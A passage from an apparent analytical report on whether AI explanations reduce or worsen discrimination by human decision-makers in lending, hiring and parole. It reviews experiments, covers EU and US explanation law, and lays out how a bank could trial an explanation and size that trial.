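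Participants did not rely much on the advice. When it came without explanations, they agreed with it 58.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for someone who ignored it. This is like copying the advice in about 18% of cases and ignoring it in the rest, which would narrow a 20-point gap to about 16 points.

The evidence that explanations improved on unexplained advice is weaker. The paper calls the improvement marginal in its abstract but significant in its conclusion. The published p-values for the gaps come from tests for any difference among the three conditions, so they do not show whether explanations improved on the advice alone.

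The number of decisions is a more serious problem and affects both comparisons. An unbiased person judging four Black and four White candidates will rarely be equally accurate for both groups. Because the measure leaves out which group was judged more accurately, these chance gaps do not average out to zero. They shrink only as the number of decisions grows, and participants made four times as many decisions with fairness explanations as they did alone.

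By a rough calculation, chance alone would give an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time an average accuracy gap between races of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The participants' gaps were 26.6, 16.7 and 11.1 points. Chance could therefore produce nearly the whole pattern without any change in how fairly people decided.

Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The results for sex are also consistent with chance. The gap between men and women shrank about as much as the racial gap, even though the explanations concerned only ethnicity. The researchers could check this without new participants by comparing eight matched decisions from each condition.

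Participants' PPV, the share of their parole denials that were correct, rose from 45% when they decided alone to 53% with advice and 63% with explanations. The 45% figure is hard to reconcile with an average accuracy of 60%, which makes the apparent benefit less clear. Half of the candidates reoffended, so anyone who is right in more than half of their decisions must also be right in more than half of their denials. The calculation may have counted participants who denied nobody parole as having a PPV of zero, which would happen most often with only eight decisions.

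Varying the order of the conditions evened out the effects of practice and fatigue, but people who saw the bias charts first may have remained alert to race when they later worked alone. That would make the explanations look less effective than they are. With only 48 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

The charts were random, so any benefit from the explanations could not have come from identifying bad advice. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with explanations (56.6%) as without them. They correctly identified the amount of bias shown on the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the explained advice as harder to use, giving it a usability score of 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for unexplained advice.

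### Explanations fitted to the user's own criteria

Designers can also try to make explanations more convincing by adapting them to the reader. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this with 167 participants. They first had participants make decisions without AI and estimated from the answers how much weight each person gave to each input. Participants then made 50 decisions, each time giving an initial answer, seeing the AI's prediction and explanation, and giving a final answer.

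The predictions came from the AI unchanged, but the researchers altered the explanations by mixing in the participant's own weights:

displayed weight = α × participant's weight + (1 − α) × AI's weight

At α = 0 the explanation was accurate, and at α = 1 it showed only the participant's own criteria. Nobody told participants about this until afterwards.

| Task | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|
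| Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | Rose when α was at least 0.75 |
| Would this person like a second date? | Rose when α was at least 0.75, and also at 0.25 |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | No significant change |

People judging defendants still reported more trust and satisfaction when the explanations matched their own criteria. A developer who chose explanations by user preference could select the less accurate one. Yang, Kagawa and Baba also found that tailored explanations made participants more similar in how easily they could be swayed, so an employer could not rely on a few sceptical staff to resist.

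The formula shows how fitting could hide discrimination, although the experiment did not measure how decisions differed between groups. Suppose an AI lowers a woman's score by 10 points for her gender and 4 for her income, while the loan officer would take off nothing for gender and 12 points for income. At α = 0.75, the chart shows −2.5 for gender and −10 for income, so the refusal appears to be based mainly on income, which the officer already considers a good reason. If the officer marked women down more than the AI does, the same method would lengthen the gender bar and seem to confirm the officer's prejudice.

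In the reoffending task, 71.8% of participants disagreed that adjusting the explanations was acceptable. Nearly all (95.2%) wanted people to be told about the adjustment, and 64.7% thought telling them should be compulsory.

### Showing people their own bias

An earlier system also estimated people's criteria, but used the estimates to teach them to make fairer decisions. In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) asked 459 people to predict who had a high income or which borrowers were a credit risk, then selected 99 whose answers had favoured White people or men.

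About half of the participants saw their own criteria next to a fairer version calculated from the same answers, with examples of people they should have judged differently. The others saw only their rates for each demographic group, for example that they had rated 25.4% of White people and 12.2% of non-White people as high earners. After five rounds, many participants in both groups had become fairer, and the improvement did not differ significantly between the two methods.

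The fuller explanation did more to make people reconsider what fairness requires, but there is no good evidence that it changed their decisions more than showing them two percentages did. It is also unclear how much either method helped, because Yang and colleagues had no comparison group without feedback, and people selected for unusually biased answers tend to look less biased when tested again. The instructions also asked everyone to choose equal shares from both groups, and participants could earn a bonus for being fair, which most employers do not offer their recruiters.

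### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs change the timing of the AI's advice rather than the explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts that make people reason for themselves, reduced overreliance on AI more than simple explanations did.

Two years earlier, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* had measured how one such design affects racial disparities. Its 1,156 participants did the task from *Disparate Interactions*, predicting the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Each judged 40 defendants and could see their race. Some also saw a risk tool's estimate straight away, while others gave their own first and could revise it after seeing the tool's. Another group saw the tool's estimate with a list of the inputs that had raised or lowered it.

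When participants saw the tool's estimate straight away, their answers relative to the tool's were 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants. When they decided first, this difference fell to 0.6 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.053). By a rough calculation that treats every answer as independent, the improvement was almost four standard errors. Participants who decided first were also the most accurate. With explanations, the difference between Black and White defendants remained significant, although Green and Chen had hoped that listing the inputs would stop people from counting criminal history twice.

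A second measure, the tool's influence on people's answers, shows an even larger improvement but is harder to interpret. When the tool's estimate was higher than people's own, its influence on participants who saw it straight away was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for White defendants, a gap of 0.38. The gap was 0.07 for participants who gave their own answer before seeing the estimate. However, Green and Chen measured the influence on this group from each person's own first answer, and on the other group from the average answer of people without the tool. Any racial bias in people's first answers therefore dropped out of the calculation only for the group that answered before seeing the estimate.

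The tool did not use race, and the researchers did not build it to discriminate. Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation might help a loan officer who judges women fairly resist a biased AI, because the officer would have to change a decision to follow the AI's bias. It could help less if the officer already distrusts women, because the officer's first decision would also be biased.

### Tests with a biased AI

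Few of these designs have faced the problem they are meant to solve:

| Design | Advice in the experiment | Decisions compared between groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness explanations | Balanced, with half of it wrong | Yes |
| Explanations fitted to the user | Ordinary predictions | No |
| Guidance based on the user's own bias | None | Yes |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Ordinary risk tool | Yes |
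| Bias disclosure with ordinary explanations | Biased against women | Yes |

The bias disclosure in the last row only made up for the harm that the explanations had done. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a more encouraging result from a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The company's evaluators used ordinary explanations of the AI's decisions, but the researchers varied how much other information the evaluators had about each applicant. The smaller set had 12 data points and the larger one had 70, according to *Better together* (2025), a W. P. Carey School of Business article about the study. The AI relied heavily on applicants' online gaming activity, and its decisions were biased by gender.

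Explanations combined with the larger set of information led evaluators to rethink the AI's decisions. Gender gaps shrank, and the default rate fell to 3.1%, lower than when either the AI or the evaluators worked alone with the same information. Neither explanations nor the extra information was enough to produce these results alone.

The researchers found that evaluators connected the inputs in the explanation with facts they had overlooked, some of which could correct the AI's mistakes. An evaluator who learns that gaming lowered an applicant's score can look through 70 data points for better evidence about whether the applicant will repay. Participants in the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues had only six facts about each borrower, which left them little evidence to weigh against the AI's reasons. The microloan evaluators were also professionals, so the amount of information may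 not fully explain their better result.

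## Relying on explanations as a safeguard in law and practice

A bank may explain its AI's recommendations to loan officers deciding whether to follow them, to rejected applicants who want to understand or contest the refusal, and to auditors investigating whether the system discriminates. The experiments described so far mainly tested explanations for decision-makers. They are evidence against relying on explanations to help loan officers prevent discrimination, but they do not refute the case for an applicant's right to reasons or for using explanations in audits.

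The research literature often blurs these uses. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) sorts the claims in 175 articles published from 2016 onwards into seven types. The vaguest is that explanations make AI fairer in general. The others are that explanations help people measure bias, find its sources, reduce it, judge whether a system is fair, see the system as fairer, or apply their own idea of fairness. Deck and colleagues found that many claims did not specify who would benefit or how, gave no moral reason for the kind of fairness they pursued, or overstated what the methods could do.

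Three of the four people who wrote the survey also ran the biography experiment, so the doubts it raises about decision-makers are not independent of that study. Its literature search dates from September 2022, before most of the experiments on decisions.

### What each reader can do with an explanation

The main argument for giving decision-makers explanations is that someone such as a loan officer can stop an unfair refusal before it harms anyone. Deck and colleagues accept that human judgement may be needed to weigh conflicting values and overrule intolerable results. But they point out that LIME and SHAP only indicate whether the AI used a protected feature, and such use is an unreliable sign of unfairness. They also warn of "humans-in-the-loophole", people whose presence satisfies a rule but who approve whatever the model recommends.

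Applicants know their own circumstances better than officers or auditors do. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and gives two missed payments as the reason, but she has never missed one. She can spot the mistake at once and ask the bank to correct it. Her right to be told the reason is valuable even if showing the same reason to the loan officer would not have improved the decision.

Loan applicants cannot tell from their own explanations how the bank treats other people. A woman might learn that she needs to earn £6,000 more to get the loan, while a man with the same finances learns that he needs only £2,000 more. Both explanations are accurate and useful, but neither applicant would discover the difference.

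Applicants would also struggle to detect a false reason. Deck and colleagues cite a proof that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether it is truthful. They also cite an experiment suggesting that companies have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to expose unfair treatment, because that explanation attracts the fewest complaints. Surveys of applicants would not reveal the problem, because people tend to rate a decision as fair when it favors them, and explanations can raise fairness ratings even for a system that researchers have described as unfair.

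Auditors can compare many cases and, if they have access to the model, test what an explanation suggests. Suppose an auditor finds from the acceptance rates alone that a bank accepts 60% of men and 45% of women. If the explanations often present the applicant's college as a major factor, the auditor can remove that input, retrain the model and run it on the same applications. If the gap in the model's recommendations shrinks from 15 points to 6, the explanations have helped to find a cause.

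Explanations are much weaker as proof that a model is fair, because of proxies and fairwashing. Deck and colleagues add that equally accurate models may have different explanations, so a company could deploy the one whose explanation looks fairest.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk, with some exceptions. Three of its articles concern explanations or the understanding they are meant to provide.

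Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisation that uses it, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks, and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it automatically, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination.

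Neither article requires a bar chart or any other particular method. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that the Act requires that overseers can interpret the output but does not mandate explainable AI techniques.

Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It is meant for decisions based mainly on the AI's output, according to the recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*.

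As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to AI used in lending or hiring. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A bank's existing system may remain exempt after December 2027 until its design changes significantly.

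The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. But the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in the Act's chapter on monitoring and remedies, separate from the requirements for high-risk systems, so it could have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The counterargument is that a right concerning high-risk systems has no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

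### Data protection and credit notices

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, but its strongest rights concern decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

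A bank cannot avoid these rules just by having an employee sign off on a score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports. The case for treating a score as the decision is stronger when loan officers rarely depart from it.

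In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court clarified what explanation a person must receive. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how, and a complex formula does not meet this requirement.

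The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that thinks the information contains a trade secret must submit it to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

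These rules should make it easier for applicants to learn when a company has used their gender directly. They offer less protection against proxies, because a bank can truthfully tell a woman that her college counted against her without mentioning that its model penalises women's colleges in general.

US credit law has the same limitation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice. The notice must either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender considered, so the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

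The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving applicants more than four reasons is unlikely to help them, and it does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

### No duty to show that explanations make decisions fairer

These are the main duties:

| Rule | Who needs to understand | Purpose | Application in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the AI | Interpret its output and use it appropriately | From 2 December 2027 for lending and hiring |
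| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the AI | Recognise its limits and override it when necessary | From 2 December 2027 for lending and hiring |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | Learn the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The affected person | Understand and challenge automated decisions | Applies |
| Regulation B | The rejected credit applicant | Learn the main reasons for the refusal | Applies |

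Only Articles 13 and 14 deal directly with what the people who use the AI's recommendations understand. The AI Act also requires organisations to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence and training, and to support their staff's general knowledge of AI. Lewis Silkin notes that the July amendment requires no specific outcome for the duty to support staff knowledge, so organisations need to document their training but not certify what each employee has learned.

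None of the rules in the table requires evidence that explanations make final decisions fairer. A bank could satisfy Article 14 with a chart that officers understand, even if the chart led them to refuse more women. The AI Act requires developers to check their data for bias, but that check happens before any loan officer sees a recommendation. Anti-discrimination law still applies to the decisions, and a clear explanation would not excuse unlawful treatment.

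Based on their experiment with professionals, Gaudeul and colleagues recommend closing this gap by testing both the AI and the decisions people make with it.

### Human oversight by 1,411 professionals

In the experiment, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much they would repay if someone lent them 100 points. Gaudeul and colleagues used the results to train AI models to predict which applicants would perform well. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries to choose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. The human resources staff hired people for the adding task, and the bankers granted loans. Both groups earned more if they chose well, and applicants earned money if they were chosen.

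The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to use a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 to use a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told participants which kind of AI they had and showed them its preferences. They also told the generic group that the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Both AI groups also saw explanations based on LIME. A sign beside each fact about an applicant showed whether that fact had raised or lowered the AI's rating, for example a plus for "male" and a minus for "female". No group received recommendations without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped or did harm. It tests whether professionals prevent discrimination when they have both an explanation and a warning about bias.

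Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and those who used the generic AI were less likely to choose Italians than those who had no AI. German participants who used the fair AI still favoured Germans.

The evidence that oversight failed to stop a biased AI is clearer for nationality than for gender. Without AI, participants favoured women, and both AIs reduced this preference. Among male participants, the generic AI turned a preference for women into a preference for men, while the fair AI left no apparent gender bias.

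Participants were not obeying the AI blindly. Even when it strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only 55% of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed a coin. They would have made better choices by following it:

| | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers that bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
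| Sums solved by the people that human resources staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the people the AI recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

The professionals therefore gained almost nothing from the AI's accuracy but still adopted some of its bias. Because they relied little on the AI's advice, they had little room to follow the generic AI less, which makes the comparison between the two AIs less informative. People could also follow two systems equally often while rejecting different kinds of recommendation, so equal rates of following would not prove that oversight had failed, and the change in who was chosen is better evidence.

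The professionals rated the two AIs as equally fair, although they knew that one used gender and nationality. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with how often they followed the AI. In the biography experiment, by contrast, people who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI much lower, and lower ratings were associated with more overrides. The professionals may have objected less to the use of protected features or paid less attention to the signs beside each fact.

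The sample was more realistic than the online workers in most earlier studies, but it was not typical of everyone in these jobs. The researchers excluded about a third of the professionals who started the survey because they failed comprehension questions about the task. Hiring someone to add numbers is also simpler than filling a real vacancy.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 participants afterwards. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which explanations do not provide.

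### A trial before the explanation goes live

A bank could test whether an explanation makes its own decisions fairer by running a trial before introducing it. Half of the loan officers, chosen at random, would see applications with the AI's recommendation, and the other half would see the same material plus the explanation. The bank could add a third group without any AI to measure the effect of the recommendations themselves, but it does not need this group to judge the explanation.

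The officers in the trial should be the bank's own staff, with their usual bonus and time for each file. They should have to click to open the explanation if they will have to do so in everyday work. The bank should compare everyone in the two groups, including officers who never opened the explanation. Leaving them out would hide the effect of officers avoiding it, and their incentives can influence whether they do.

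The bank needs two kinds of test case. One is matched applications, which are copies of real files that differ only in whether the applicant is a woman or a man. The bank runs each version through the AI so that officers see the recommendation and explanation it would produce. No officer should see both versions, because that would reveal the purpose of the trial. The bank can also change details such as the applicant's college to test for proxy bias.

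Matched applications cannot show whether a decision was right, so the bank also needs past loans with known results. It can use these to count corrective and detrimental overrides for women and men. But the bank granted all of these loans, so they include few of the applicants it would normally refuse.

In the EU, a bank that wants to compare how its real decisions treat different ethnic groups may need sensitive personal data. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* extends the legal basis for using such data in bias detection and correction to organisations that use AI systems, where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

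### How many decisions the trial needs

The main result is the change in the gap between the two acceptance rates:

change in gap = (men's rate − women's rate with the explanation) − (men's rate − women's rate without it)

Suppose officers without the explanation accept 55% of men and 45% of women, a gap of 10 points. Officers with the explanation accept 55% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 15 points. The explanation has widened the gap by 5 points.

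There are four cells in this comparison: women and men, each with and without the explanation. If acceptance rates are near 50%, the number of decisions needed in each cell is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d²

where d is the change in the gap that the bank wants to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. The factor of 4 is there because random error in all four acceptance rates affects the result. For a change of 5 points, n is 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or 3,136.

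| Change in the gap | Decisions in each cell | Total decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 19,600 | 78,400 |
| 5 points | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 9 points | 968 | 3,872 |
| 10 points | 784 | 3,136 |

Goyal and colleagues' estimates imply a 9-point change for explanations with a gender bar. A bank that plans for an effect this large could miss a smaller one that would still affect many applicants.

The formula treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same officer tend to resemble one another. If each officer judges equal numbers of women and men, general strictness matters little, because it lowers both acceptance rates. The main problem is that some officers have a larger gender gap than others. The number of officers needed in each group is then roughly

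k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + 0.5 ÷ m) ÷ d²

where m is the number of women, and also of men, that each officer judges, and τ is the standard deviation of the officers' true gender gaps. If each officer judges 20 women and 20 men and all have the same underlying gap, the trial needs 157 officers in each group. If their gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points, it needs 220, or 440 officers and 17,600 decisions in total.

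Giving each officer more files helps only up to a point. If each officer reviewed the files of 100 women and 100 men, the trial would need 95 officers per group. Even with unlimited files, it would need at least 63 per group, because the bank has to distinguish the effect of the explanation from the differences between officers.

The bank can reduce these numbers by using the same applications in both groups and adjusting for their quality in the analysis. If differences between applications explain 40% of the variation in decisions, the number of decisions per cell falls from 3,136 to about 1,900, before the correction for repeated decisions by the same officer.

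A small lender may still have too few officers for the trial, but several lenders that use the same AI could run it together if their officers work under similar conditions. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision, may be another option. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest using them to study human oversight. EU countries have until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one, according to Lewis Silkin.

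### When to withdraw the explanation

The bank should decide before the trial what result would make it drop the explanation. Otherwise, a manager who likes the new display could dismiss a bad result as chance.

The bank could withdraw the explanation only if the trial finds a statistically significant increase in the gap. With 3,136 independent decisions in each cell, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points. If the trial finds that the gap grew by 3 points, the plausible range runs from a reduction of 0.5 points to an increase of 6.5. Because this range includes zero, the bank would keep the explanation, although it may well be harmful.

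Under a stricter rule, the bank would keep the explanation only if the trial ruled out an increase in the gap of 5 points or more. The same result would then lead the bank to withdraw it. If the trial found an increase of 1 point, the range would end at 4.5, and the explanation could stay. An explanation with no effect on the gap would pass this test about 80% of the time. The stricter rule makes more sense for a safeguard, because it requires evidence that the explanation doesn't widen the gap by that much.

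The rule also needs to cover mistakes, because the gap between women and men can shrink if officers wrongly refuse more men, as happened with error rates in the biography experiment. The bank could limit how much wrongful refusals may increase for either group, and check this on the past loans with known results.

After some weeks, both groups of officers should judge new matched applications without AI. This phase tests whether officers who used the explanation now treat women and men differently from officers who saw only recommendations. To know whether a change is an improvement, the bank must also measure how differently each group treated women and men before the trial. Detecting a lasting difference of 5 points takes as many decisions as the main comparison, so a bank that can collect only a few hundred should treat a reassuring result with caution.

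Removing the chart from the loan officer's screen would not affect the applicant's right to reasons or the auditor's access to the model. It would not necessarily breach Article 14 of the AI Act either, because the Act does not prescribe explainable AI techniques. The bank would still have to make sure officers can interpret the recommendations, for example by training them on the system's known errors and giving them written guidance on when to override it.
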